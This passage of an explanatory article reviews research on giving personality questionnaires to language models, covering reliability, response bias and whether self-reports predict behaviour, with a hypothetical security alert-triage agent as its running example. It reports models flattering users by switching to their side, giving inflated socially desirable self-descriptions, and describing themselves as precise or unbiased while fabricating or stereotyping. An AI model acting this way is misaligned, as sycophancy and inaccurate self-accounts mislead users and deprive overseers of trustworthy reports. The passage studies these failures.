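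The researchers also compared the two questionnaires. If both measure extraversion, a simulated respondent who scores high on extraversion in one should score high on it in the other. Scores for different traits should be clearly less correlated. The researchers wanted same-trait correlations to exceed different-trait correlations by at least 0.40.

| Model | Average correlation, same trait on both tests | Gap to the correlations with other traits |
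|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | 0.00 | −0.02 |

Instruction training made the largest difference, followed by size. The last column matters for models like GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose two extraversion-type scores agree well, but so do its scores for traits that ought to be fairly separate. The models' scores also correlated with 11 other questionnaires roughly as people's scores do. Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness, for example, correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement. But these are still correlations between sets of ratings, and a model that has learned which words go together could produce them without any tendency to work hard.

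Prompts could change the scores a lot. Serapio-García and colleagues wrote prompts from 104 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative", and added words like "a bit" or "extremely" to set a trait at one of nine levels. In 11 of the 12 models they tested this way, the rank correlation between the requested level and the resulting score averaged at least 0.80. Traits the prompt didn't target moved less, though conscientiousness and neuroticism still shifted somewhat. Part of this effect is the models following instructions, since "talkative" appears in both the prompts and the questionnaire, but the requested traits also showed in social media posts the models wrote.

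Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* presents the method as the first scientifically validated personality test framework for chatbots. The abstract of the 2025 version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, more carefully limits the finding to some models "under specific prompting configurations". High alphas across 1,250 biographies mean that a prompt that changes one answer about conscientiousness tends to change the others too, not that the Assistant has a fixed level of conscientiousness. Because prompts shape these scores so easily, a vendor could probably raise the alert agent's score by adding "extremely thorough" to the system prompt.

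Models give consistent self-reports when a prompt assigns them a persona. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told seven models to act as a worker with strong, moderate or few signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), or gave them no persona. The models described a workday and filled in a 12-item ADHD scale that runs from 0 to 36. Across 3,473 separate conversations, the average self-report was 1.2 for the mildest persona, 18.5 for the moderate one and 29.0 for the strongest. The assigned persona accounted for 92 per cent of the variance in self-reports, and unexplained differences between runs accounted for about 7 per cent. The 92 per cent figure is high in large part because the researchers chose personas that were far apart.

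In another 1,370 conversations, the models talked for 18 turns with a neutral partner and filled in the scale after turns 6, 12 and 18. Three of the seven models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, also rated the persona as observers, using the conversation but not the instructions.

| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
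| Strong | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Moderate | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |

The models' self-reports stayed stable as the conversations went on, while observers' scores for the persona fell. The observers had agreed closely with five psychologists on a sample of 20 of the workday accounts, so their scores are not arbitrary. But they agreed less with one another later in the conversations, and Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues note that the topic may have moved away from anything that would reveal ADHD. The decline also varied by model, with observers' scores for the strong persona falling by 5.5 points for GPT 5.1 and by 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

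The self-reports may have been steady because the persona's description was still in the session each time the model filled in the scale, so the model could copy its answers from it. Models without a persona had no description to copy from, and their self-reports varied more from run to run, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, compared with 1.5 for the mildest persona and 2.6 for the strongest. They also rated themselves 14.7 on average, while observers of the same accounts rated them 2.2.

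### Evidence that answers shift

Early tests of default personas found that some models answered much more consistently than others. Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2023), in *Personality testing of Large Language Models*, gave seven models the same questionnaires twice, five days apart. They measured agreement between the two sets of answers with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For conscientiousness on a Big Five test, GPT-4o scored 0.94 and GPT-4 scored −0.20. Two rounds of testing are too few to establish how stable any of these models was, and all of the models are now old.

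Tosato and colleagues ran a much larger test, called PERSIST and published at the AAAI conference in 2026. They collected more than two million responses to the 44-item Big Five Inventory and a 27-item questionnaire on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Their abstract lists 25 open-source models, but the methods section lists 29 models, including two Claude models whose weights are not public. They put the questions in 250 random orders, rewrote each question in 100 ways, changed the persona, switched step-by-step reasoning on and off, and kept or removed the earlier conversation. Except in the reasoning experiment, they set the temperature to 0, so differences in the answers came from these changes rather than random sampling.

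Tosato and colleagues found that changing only the order of the questions changed models' answers. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts) had an average standard deviation above 0.3 on five-point items. That average is based on few models, since the methods section lists only three known to be that large. Tosato and colleagues also rewrote the human-centred items, for example changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", but the answers varied about as much as before.

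Keeping earlier questions and answers in the context made the models below 50 billion parameters much less consistent and the four larger ones more consistent. However, the larger models varied more when the researchers paraphrased the questions than when they only shuffled them. A team that tests a large model in one long session with fixed wording will therefore tend to overestimate its consistency.

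Step-by-step reasoning generally made answers less consistent, although it usually made the models more certain of each one. Both can happen when a model's reasoning varies between runs. Suppose it leads the model to answer 4 in half the runs and 2 in the other half, and the model gives the chosen digit a probability of 0.99 by the time it writes it. The answers would still have a standard deviation of 1. Tosato and colleagues suggest that models produce different justifications in different runs and then answer accordingly. They ran this experiment at a temperature of 0.6, so random draws early in the reasoning could have changed the rest of it.

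### How much instability is 0.3?

Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack "the architectural foundations necessary for genuine behavioral consistency". Their average standard deviation of 0.3 does not support so strong a conclusion. If a model answers 5 in 225 of the 250 orders and 4 in the other 25, the standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, although only one answer in ten has moved, and only by one point. The same average could also hide larger shifts, for example if seven items in ten never moved and the other three each had a standard deviation of 1.

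The figure also describes single items, whereas a trait score is an average. Each trait on the 27-item questionnaire has nine items. If the errors on the nine are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the trait score is 0.3 / √9 = 0.1. If all nine answers move up or down together, nothing cancels and the trait score varies by the full 0.3. Between these extremes, with n items whose errors have a standard deviation s and correlate with one another at c, the trait score has a standard deviation of

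s × √((1 + (n − 1) × c) / n)

For s = 0.3, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Nine items | Sixty items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Lengthening a questionnaire makes trait scores less sensitive to independent errors, but it barely helps when items share the same error. The type of error probably depends on what the tester changes. Paraphrasing each item separately should produce mostly independent errors. Shuffling the order while earlier answers remain in view could produce shared errors, because a model that happens to start with several high ratings may keep giving high ratings. Judging whether trait scores are unstable requires knowing how errors on different items correlate, which can't be determined from an average of item-level standard deviations.

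*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports results from 20 repetitions of the Big Five Inventory. The standard deviations of GPT-5's trait scores ranged from 0.16 for conscientiousness to 0.37 for extraversion. If the extraversion score averages about nine items with independent errors, each item's answers would need a standard deviation of roughly 1.1 points to produce that figure. So either individual answers varied a lot between repetitions or they shifted together.

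These figures are small compared with the differences between people, whose scores on the five traits have standard deviations of 0.66 to 0.90. But models may differ from each other much less than people do, which would make them harder to tell apart. GPT-5 averaged 4.69 for conscientiousness and GPT-4o averaged 4.12, a difference that 20 repetitions can easily establish. For extraversion, though, they averaged 3.10 and 3.15, and both averaged 4.27 for agreeableness, so a questionnaire precise enough to rank people may not be precise enough to rank these two models on either trait.

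### Errors that all the items share

One shared error is a habit of agreeing with every statement. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) tested for this by comparing answers to items such as "I am extraverted" with answers to their opposites. Once the scores for the opposite items are reversed, both kinds should average about the same. If a respondent strongly agreed with everything, the ordinary items would average 5 and the reversed ones 1, a difference of 4. The average difference was close to zero among about a million people who had taken the test online, 0.6 for GPT-4, and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's figure was within the human range, though higher than 89 per cent of people's.

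Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, extended the idea to 56 more recent models. They treat an answer as the sum of a trait, a bias towards one end of the scale, and noise. The trait pushes answers to "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" in opposite directions, while the bias pushes them in the same direction. If a model answers 4 to both, its neuroticism score is 4 based on the first item alone, 2 based on the second alone, and 3 based on both. Adding more items like the first would make the score of 4 look more reliable without making it more accurate.

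If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who score high on the ordinary items will score low on the reversed ones (before any reversal), so the two averages will be negatively correlated. If they differ mainly in bias, the correlation will be positive. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the models. On this account, the share of the variation that comes from bias is (1 + correlation) / 2, or 9 per cent for people and 84 per cent for models. Across the Big Five, the share ranged from 9 to 16 per cent for people and from 81 to 90 per cent for models.

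Meyer and colleagues then compared 29 scales and tasks, including tests of risk-taking. The models' internal consistency (alpha) was between 0.85 and 0.96 when all or nearly all the items pointed the same way, but fell to about zero when the items were balanced. More capable models had less response bias, but the researchers could test only ten proprietary models, and even these had more bias than the average person. The bias was also stable for each model within a given type of questionnaire, with some models leaning towards agreement and others towards disagreement. Such models behave consistently, but words like "neurotic" or "conscientious" don't accurately describe that behaviour.

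Meyer and colleagues used the IPIP-NEO, the same questionnaire on which Serapio-García and colleagues obtained alphas in the 0.90s, and its items are nearly balanced. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of variation. Giving a single model different biographies and trait adjectives moves it along something that resembles a human trait, so its answers change together in the expected directions. Default answers vary between models mostly because the models use the scale differently. Kocielnik and colleagues likewise found average alphas of 0.79 to 0.86 when they assigned personas, as high as in human samples, though the scores did not predict behaviour. The evidence for reliability is therefore weakest for comparing different vendors' models without assigned personas, which is the comparison a buyer would want to make.

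### Socially desirable answers

Balanced items do not protect against a respondent who knows which answers look good. A model that answers to make a good impression, or that training has pushed towards favourable self-descriptions, will give 5 to "Does a thorough job" and 1 to "Can be somewhat careless", just as a truly conscientious respondent would.

Salecha and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, varied how many questions they asked an earlier generation of models and found that the answers shifted towards the socially desirable end. GPT-4's answers shifted by 1.20 human standard deviations and Llama 3's by 0.98. A shift of 1.20 would move an average person past 88 per cent of the population.

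Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured how far newer models could move their scores. They wrote 50 personas with known Big Five profiles and had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answer as each persona twice, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. With ordinary ratings, all five traits shifted significantly in the desirable direction in every model. These shifts show that the questionnaire is easy to fake, but they don't measure how much a model distorts its answers when nobody has asked it to.

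Okada and colleagues also tried a remedy from recruitment testing. They paired almost equally desirable statements about different traits and asked which one described the respondent better, so a respondent who wanted to look good would gain little by choosing one over the other. With this format, only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant. It recovered the personas' real profiles somewhat less well, but it collected half as many answers, which may explain part of the loss.

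Training probably contributes to socially desirable answers in ordinary use. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, compared base models with their instruction-trained versions and found that the training moved scores towards socially desirable traits. In PERSIST, larger models also scored higher on agreeableness and conscientiousness, often above the usual human range. These high scores may partly explain why their answers were steadier, because an answer close to 5 has little room to vary.

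*FATE-5* (2026) notes that widely available questionnaire items may appear in training data, and it used separate questionnaires to train and evaluate its model. Familiar wording could make a model's answers more consistent even if the model has no stable underlying tendency. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports coherent and fairly stable profiles, with personality traits steadier than psychiatric symptoms, but says the profiles may reflect common patterns of language.

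### Whether the items hang together as they do in people

Psychologists who use a test developed for one population on another check for measurement invariance. A test has this property if people with the same level of a trait give the same answers, apart from chance, whichever group they belong to. For example, an extraversion test is invariant between Boston and San Francisco if equally extraverted people in the two cities tend to answer alike. If the test is not invariant, a score of 4 reflects a different level of extraversion in each city, and comparing the cities' average scores is a mistake even if the test is reliable within each city.

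One sign that a personality test doesn't work on a model is that its items no longer form the expected groups. Sühr and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answer a 60-item Big Five test as 100 different personas, then checked statistically for these groups. In people, the items form five clear groups, and answers to reversed items run opposite to the others. None of the three models produced the five groups, and only GPT-4 showed even limited separation of the reversed items. Sühr and colleagues conclude that either these models do not have personality in the human sense or the test measures something else in them. They could not analyze the default persona without first introducing some variation, because its answers varied too little.

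Newer models can do better when they imitate people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) used models as stand-ins for individual people. Items from the Big Five Inventory fell into the expected groups in four models, including gpt-oss-120b and Qwen 3.5 Plus, and almost always did so again in resampled data. So the failure that Sühr and colleagues found is not a fixed limit of language models. This result may have little to do with default personas, though, since a model that imitates a varied population well should reproduce how that population's answers cluster.

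Zierahn and colleagues gave 244 models from 49 families the Big Five questionnaire whose items best suited language models. Differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits had correlations of at least 0.92, so four separate scores provided little more information than one would have. *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models*, a review, cites statistically significant and reproducible differences between four commercial models. This is compatible with the 3 per cent figure, because even a very small difference can be statistically significant with enough repetitions.

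Researchers could instead build a questionnaire around the ways models differ. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) started with 240 items and kept 100, which formed five groups, including responsiveness, guardedness and verbosity. The results are excellent by the usual standards, with alphas between 0.93 and 0.97 and correlations of at least 0.965 between scores from separate runs. The groups stayed largely the same when the researchers removed one developer's models at a time, though verbosity depended heavily on OpenAI's models.

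Yet the scores depended on how the researchers asked the question. Some items asked the model to rate itself on a tendency, and others tested the same tendency with a scenario. The two formats ranked the 25 models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. The alert team could have the same problem if it asked several vendors' agents whether they escalate when in doubt, then described a doubtful alert and asked what they would do. Each method could give a repeatable ranking, but with a different agent ranked as the most careful.

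## Whether what a model says about itself predicts what it does

The alert agent may rate itself 5 out of 5 for "Does a thorough job" every time someone asks, but the rating is useful only if it predicts thorough work. Psychologists use the term predictive validity for how well a test score predicts behaviour outside the test. To measure it, researchers need a questionnaire score and a record of what the same model did in a task that doesn't mention the questionnaire. They need many such pairs, because a single match between score and behaviour could be a coincidence.

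### Coherent answers, unrelated behaviour

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) first gave the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation (self-control and sticking to goals) to six base models and their instruction-trained versions. Post-training made the answers steadier on five of the six scores and made the scores relate to one another more as they do in people. In the trained models, self-regulation rose with conscientiousness and fell with neuroticism, whereas the base models showed no reliable link between self-regulation and neuroticism. On their own, these questionnaire results might suggest that post-training gives a model a well-organised character.

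The researchers then tested 12 instruction-trained models on four tasks adapted from psychology experiments. The models ranged from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Task | What the model does | What the researchers score |
|---|---|---|
| Card game | Decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards earn points and bad ones lose them | The number of cards, as a measure of risk-taking |
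| Bias | Pairs names from two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad" | How strongly the pairings favour one group |
| Honesty | Answers factual questions, half of them containing invented names or things, and rates its confidence twice | The gap between confidence and accuracy, and the gap between the two ratings |
| Conformity | Answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposite opinion | Whether it switches to the user's side |

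Each model completed 27 runs, three for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures. For most pairs of a trait and a task, the predicted direction of the relationship came from research on humans. For example, agreeable people tend to conform more, and people with good self-regulation tend to take fewer risks.

About 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. At the usual significance threshold, chance alone would normally produce about 5 per cent, so the models' answers and actions did sometimes vary together. But only 52 per cent of the significant links, or about 12 per cent of all links, ran in the direction that human research predicts, and chance would give 50 per cent. If a team's agent rated itself as more agreeable under a new system prompt, the team would therefore not know whether to expect it to give way more often or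 less.

Larger models did somewhat better. The small Llama and Qwen models matched the human direction 43 to 50 per cent of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64 per cent, GPT-4o 68 per cent and Qwen 3 235B 82 per cent. Only Qwen 3 235B was clearly above chance, and there was roughly a one in four probability that at least one of the 12 models tested would appear so by luck.

Han and colleagues also tried to change the models' traits by telling each model to be agreeable. They then used logistic regression to test how well a model's scores predicted whether it was using the agreeable persona or the default one. A self-reported agreeableness score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds of the agreeable persona by about 52 (β = 3.95). The same increase in switching sides in the moral dilemmas multiplied the odds by 1.03 (β = 0.03), which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.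 Across three wordings of the persona, the multiplier for switching ranged from 0.95 to 1.4 (β from −0.05 to 0.32). A persona with strong self-regulation likewise raised self-regulation scores but had no detectable effect on risk-taking in the card game.

The conformity task is an imperfect test of sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. Moral dilemmas of this kind have no objectively correct answer, so a model that changes its mind after hearing another view has not necessarily given up a true belief. And if the models took "agreeable" as an instruction to be polite, they could have followed it without changing their verdicts. Even with these caveats, a reader can't tell from a high agreeableness score on the questionnaire whether a model is sycophantic, open to other views, or just polite.

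### Asking about one specific act

The 2025 experiment made it hard for the questionnaires to predict behavior. Big Five items don't refer to particular situations, and even people's scores on them predict specific acts only weakly. The models also filled in the questionnaires in one session and did the tasks in another. In their 2026 follow-up, Kocielnik and colleagues removed both obstacles, then restored each separately to see which mattered.

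They replaced the Big Five with a questionnaire based on the Theory of Planned Behaviour, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. The theory holds that a person's intention to perform a specific act depends on attitude (whether the act seems like a good idea), subjective norm (whether others seem to expect it) and perceived behavioural control (whether the person feels able to do it). The intention then leads to the act. The questionnaire's items specify the target, action, context and time. A Big Five item might ask the alert agent whether it is careful, while an item in the new questionnaire would ask whether it intends to escalate the next malware warning that only one log supports. In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

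For each task the researchers wrote two policies, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains in the card game, and judging independently or deferring when uncertain in the moral dilemmas. The model rated its attitude, intention and so on towards one policy and then did the task. The prompt did not tell it to act in line with its ratings. A behaviour score measured how closely the model followed the policy it had just rated. Testing both policies under 27 combinations of settings gave about 54 pairs of self-reports and behaviour scores per model for each task.

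When both parts took place in one session, the average correlation across the honesty, conformity and card tasks was 0.40. That is within the human range, but it means intentions and attitudes accounted for only 16 per cent of the variation in behaviour. This average excludes the bias task because the researchers expected that deliberate intention would not control automatic associations. Including the bias task lowers the average to 0.25.

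Big Five scores did not predict behaviour under the same conditions. For the three tasks in the 0.40 average, the best trait correlated with behaviour at only 0.06 or 0.07. Of 88 combinations of a model, a trait and a task, three were significant, fewer than the four or so expected by chance, and two of those three were in the opposite direction to the one expected. Having the self-description and the task in the same session was therefore not enough by itself to make a general self-description predictive.

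Models also varied widely around the average, so it can mislead about a particular model. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.75, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was at −0.53, meaning it tended to follow policies less closely the more it had endorsed them.

### Priming or a common cause

A correlation between a model's self-report and its behaviour within one session has two possible explanations. The questionnaire may prime the behaviour because its text is still in the context. This may happen even without the model's answers, since a description of a policy can work as a mild instruction to follow it. Alternatively, the two may have a common cause in the weights, where something learned in training shapes both what the model says and what it does.

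Starting a new session for the task removes the questionnaire's text without changing the model's weights, so a correlation due only to priming should disappear. Kocielnik and colleagues ran the tasks both in the same session as the questionnaire and in a new one. To measure consistency, they also correlated the self-reports between the two setups, and did the same for the behaviour. The table gives the results for intention, except in the honesty row, where the correlation with behaviour uses attitude.

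| Task | Self-report and behaviour, one session | Self-report and behaviour, separate sessions | Repeatability of self-report | Repeatability of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy (conformity task) | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking (card game) | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the link between what the models said about themselves and what they did disappeared in a fresh session. The models still described themselves in much the same way, but their behaviour changed. Several models that almost never switched to the user's side with the questionnaire in view did so 75 to 100 per cent of the time in a fresh session. The behaviour of Qwen 3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 reversed almost completely, with repeatability between −0.89 and −0.96. The overall correlation for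 Qwen 3 235B, which had matched the human pattern best in the 2025 experiment, fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

An audit can mislead if it interviews a model and then tests its behaviour in the same session. Suppose the team asks the alert agent whether it would resist a manager who wants an alert closed, then tests it with an impatient manager. The agent may well resist because its promise is still in its context. On the next shift, it starts without the promise and may give way. Kocielnik and colleagues warn that such an audit could systematically underestimate sycophancy, and they recommend testing self-report and behaviour in separate sessions.

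The sycophancy link was doubtful even within one session. For each setting, the researchers subtracted the model's scores under one policy from its scores under the opposite policy to remove any general habit of giving high or low ratings. If stated intentions guided behaviour, larger differences in intention should have gone with larger differences in behaviour. After this subtraction, the correlation in the card game rose from 0.22 to 0.46, but for sycophancy it was −0.02.

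Honesty provides the best evidence that models' self-reports and behavior have a common cause, because most of the correlation between them remained when they were measured in separate sessions. However, that correlation came largely from Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen 3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B, which had correlations between 0.86 and 0.97, while seven of the other eight models were at 0.15 or below. The averaging method also gives extra weight to very high correlations. In addition, the two sessions shared a temperature, a random seed and a system prompt. If the system prompt made a model both describe itself as more attentive to uncertainty and act that way, the correlation would remain across sessions even if the model had no lasting trait.

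Across all four tasks, two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation between what they said about themselves and what they did when the two were measured in separate sessions. Separating the sessions lowered the correlation from 0.75 to 0.65 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and raised it from 0.38 to 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B. For the other nine, it was negative or indistinguishable from zero. None of the 11 is among today's strongest models, and the tasks were short exchanges without tools, so these results may not hold for newer agents.

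The researchers also tested whether a richer identity would restore the link between self-reports and behaviour, replacing the variations in settings with 30 character descriptions. Self-reports became more repeatable in three-quarters of the model-task combinations, but none of the nine models regained a positive correlation. On the honesty task, the link weakened from 0.53 to 0.38, mainly because it fell in the models where it had been strong. The "cautious" and "bold" versions of a vendor's agent could therefore describe themselves very differently but make much the same decisions.

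### Steady behaviour behind a misleading answer

Behaviour on the bias task was the most repeatable in the study, with a repeatability of 0.98 on average and at least 0.90 in every model. Most models made strongly stereotyped pairings whether or not the questionnaire was in view. Yet the correlation between self-report and behaviour was negative. Kocielnik and colleagues interpret this to mean that models with a stronger stated intention to avoid bias go on to show more of it, as sometimes happens with people who try hard to suppress a prejudice.

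Part of the negative correlation may come from how the researchers scored the task. A model might stereotype to the same degree every time, yet rate its intention to sort the names without bias at 5 and its intention to go with its first impression at 2. Its behaviour would then fit the policy it rated lower and depart from the one it rated higher, which would produce a strong negative correlation. When the researchers compared the two policies directly on the raw bias scores, they found only a weak link of 0.16. It is safer to conclude that the models' pairings hardly changed with what they had said.

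The result still matters because a model can behave consistently while describing itself inaccurately. A tester who relied on the questionnaire would miss the most consistent behaviour of the four. Similarly, the alert agent might close alerts from one department's machines in every session while saying, with apparent sincerity, that it treats all departments alike. Someone reading the logs would quickly notice the habit.

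### Differences between models

These correlations compare each model only with itself, so self-ratings could still reflect stable differences between models. Suppose one agent consistently rates itself about 4.5 for care and escalates about 85 per cent of doubtful alerts, while another consistently rates itself about 3 and escalates about 55 per cent. Even if the small variations around each agent's average were random, making the correlation within each agent zero, the ratings would still identify the more careful agent.

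The follow-up contains some evidence of such differences. Differences between models accounted for about 54 per cent of the variation in risk-taking in the card game when the researchers varied the settings in a single session, and about 80 per cent when they used the 30 characters in separate sessions. Models that rated themselves higher on neuroticism took fewer risks on average, as human research would predict. That result is unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for the fact that the researchers examined eight pairs of a trait and a task. But models that rated themselves as more open showed more bias, the opposite of the prediction.

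With 11 models, a correlation between their averages has to reach about 0.60 to pass the usual significance test, so the study could easily have missed moderate correlations. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that self-reports may be useful for choosing between models. The evidence for this is limited and mixed, and even on the questionnaire built for language models, the models' rankings changed when the format of the items changed. A buyer choosing among three vendors would learn more from testing each vendor's agent on the same 200 old alerts than from self-reports.

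### Changing behaviour from inside the network

If training leaves a common cause in the weights, researchers should be able to find it without asking the model about itself. Zhang and colleagues looked for one in a single small model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1. They treated a trait as a pattern of internal activity that should affect responses in many situations. Their method had four steps.

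They began by writing 500 pairs of reactions for each Big Five trait. Each pair covered one situation, with one reaction typical of someone high in the trait and the other typical of someone low in it. They then ran the pairs through the model and analysed its internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They picked out features that were often active for one kind of reaction and seldom for the other. Next, they strengthened or weakened each of these features while the model wrote, and kept those that moved its text coherently towards either end of the trait. They also reworded the pairs to check that the chosen features were not simply responding to particular words.

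The researchers tested whether the features mattered elsewhere using a separate set of realistic situations, in which a user asks for advice and the model explains its reasoning and picks an option. The table shows the percentage of valid answers in which the model picked an option typical of someone high in the trait.

| Trait | Feature weakened | No change | Feature strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
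| Agreeableness | 63 | 71 | 78 |
| Conscientiousness | 83 | 87 | 90 |
| Extraversion | 40 | 45 | 66 |
| Neuroticism | 10 | 21 | 44 |
| Openness | 52 | 52 | 54 |

The effects on neuroticism and extraversion are large, and the effect on openness is tiny. The model still gave valid answers at least 94 per cent of the time. A cruder method, which pushed the model's whole internal state toward neuroticism, raised its neuroticism score to 93 per cent but left only 14 per cent of its answers usable.

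The effect of a persona prompt on the same choices varied by trait. Telling the model to be extraverted raised the figure from 45 to 57 per cent, but telling it to be conscientious left it at about 86 or 87 per cent. This suggests that Han and colleagues might have found a larger effect on behaviour with other traits and tasks. It also shows that a persona's label poorly predicts how much a model's choices will change.

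The same features also changed the model's performance on a test of social skills. Strengthening agreeableness improved its handling of anger but made it worse at several tasks that require self-direction. Strengthening neuroticism weakened rule-following and improved creative skill. Zhang and colleagues note that these gains and losses resemble those that psychologists find in people. This is some evidence that human trait words describe the model, but it is limited because the researchers chose the features for producing text that looked like the trait.

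The study's results make it plausible that one internal tendency can affect a network's behaviour across many situations. They do not show how stable that tendency is from session to session when nobody is adjusting it. The study also did not test whether questionnaire answers depend on the same features. If they don't, asking a model about itself would be a bad way to measure the tendency, even though the network could contain something very like a trait. Choosing advice for a user also differs from acting on a live system, where an agent may have to run a command or decline to.

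### When models rate their own characters

A self-description can also include a quality that the model lacks altogether, an error that correlations don't reveal. In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (Prama, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026), 22 models rated themselves from 0 to 100 on 464 pairs of opposite traits, such as orderly and chaotic or kind and cruel, with a separate call for each rating. The researchers then placed each profile on six dimensions, such as Hero-Fool and Angel-Demon, derived from the public's ratings of 2,000 fictional characters.

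Closed commercial models mostly described themselves as heroic and angelic. The closest fictional matches for GPT-5 included Data, the android in *Star Trek*. Many open models had weaker and less coherent profiles. The most prominent traits in Qwen 2.5 32B's description of itself included "genocidal", "traitorous" and "often crying". The model cannot cry, and few people would take the other two words as evidence of how it behaves. It would be inconsistent to dismiss that profile but accept GPT-5's because it is flattering.

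Prama and colleagues also measured how internally consistent each profile was. They predicted each of a model's ratings from its other 463, using the way traits go together in the public's view of fictional characters, and correlated the predictions with the actual ratings. The correlations for the closed models were between 0.76 and 0.87. But a high correlation doesn't show that a model behaves as it describes itself, because it could get one by describing any well-written hero.

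When the researchers compared the profiles with developers' published descriptions and known failures, the models' claims did not match their conduct. Models that claimed to be precise made things up, their sycophancy undercut their claims to kindness, and their failures in agent tasks contradicted their claims to obedience. The researchers conclude that the same training shapes both self-ratings and behaviour, and that self-ratings should not be treated as neutral measurements. The two can still differ, because training can teach a model to describe itself as obedient, which takes one sentence, more thoroughly than it teaches the model to obey, which may take two hundred correct steps.

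This kind of mismatch is little evidence of whether self-reports rank models correctly. Every model on a list could exaggerate its precision, and the one that claimed the most could still be the most precise. For the alert team, though, the exaggeration matters as much as the ranking, because the team's decision depends on how many real attacks the agent would close by mistake.

### Tests without self-report

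Testers can score a model's behavior instead of giving it a questionnaire. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, with prompts covering reasoning, robustness and sycophancy. Another language model graded the responses against detailed rubrics and assigned each model a communication style based on the Myers-Briggs types, a popular scheme that sorts people by four either-or choices. AA-PersonalityBench (October 2026), from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, also measures a model's style without self-report.

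Style is how a model expresses itself, such as how warm, blunt or wordy it is. A company that wants an assistant for its customers has good reason to measure style, and a model's style may be very consistent. But a style score doesn't show whether an answer is right or what the model does after giving it. Two agents reviewing the same alert could write equally measured notes saying that the evidence is incomplete, and one could then escalate the alert while the other closed it. The score also wouldn't show whether an agent had opened the log it cites, or whether it would keep to its verdict when a manager objected. In the conformity task, a model could sound firm or gentle whether or not it changed sides.

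Scoring what models do gets closer to what a buyer needs, and it reveals differences that a friendly manner could hide. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations with users of different ages and backgrounds. They used 809 measures, each defining an observable behaviour that helps or harms the user. The models showed the helpful behaviours in 68.7 per cent of evaluations but avoided the harmful ones in only 53.1 per cent. The best and worst models were 15.9 percentage points apart on helpfulness and 38.6 points apart on avoiding harm, so a buyer who judged them only by how helpful they seemed would miss most of the difference between them.

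The rankings also changed with the benchmark, the user's age and the weight given to each measure, so a buyer needs to check the scores for the setting where they will use the model.

Behavioural tests have an added source of error when a model scores them. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that their automated judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3 per cent of the cases they reviewed. Judging whether a reply supports a user's independence takes interpretation, and people disagree about it too. The alert team has an easier task, because its logs record which alerts the agent escalated and which it recommended closing.

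## What makes a model's traits change: training, long conversations and updates

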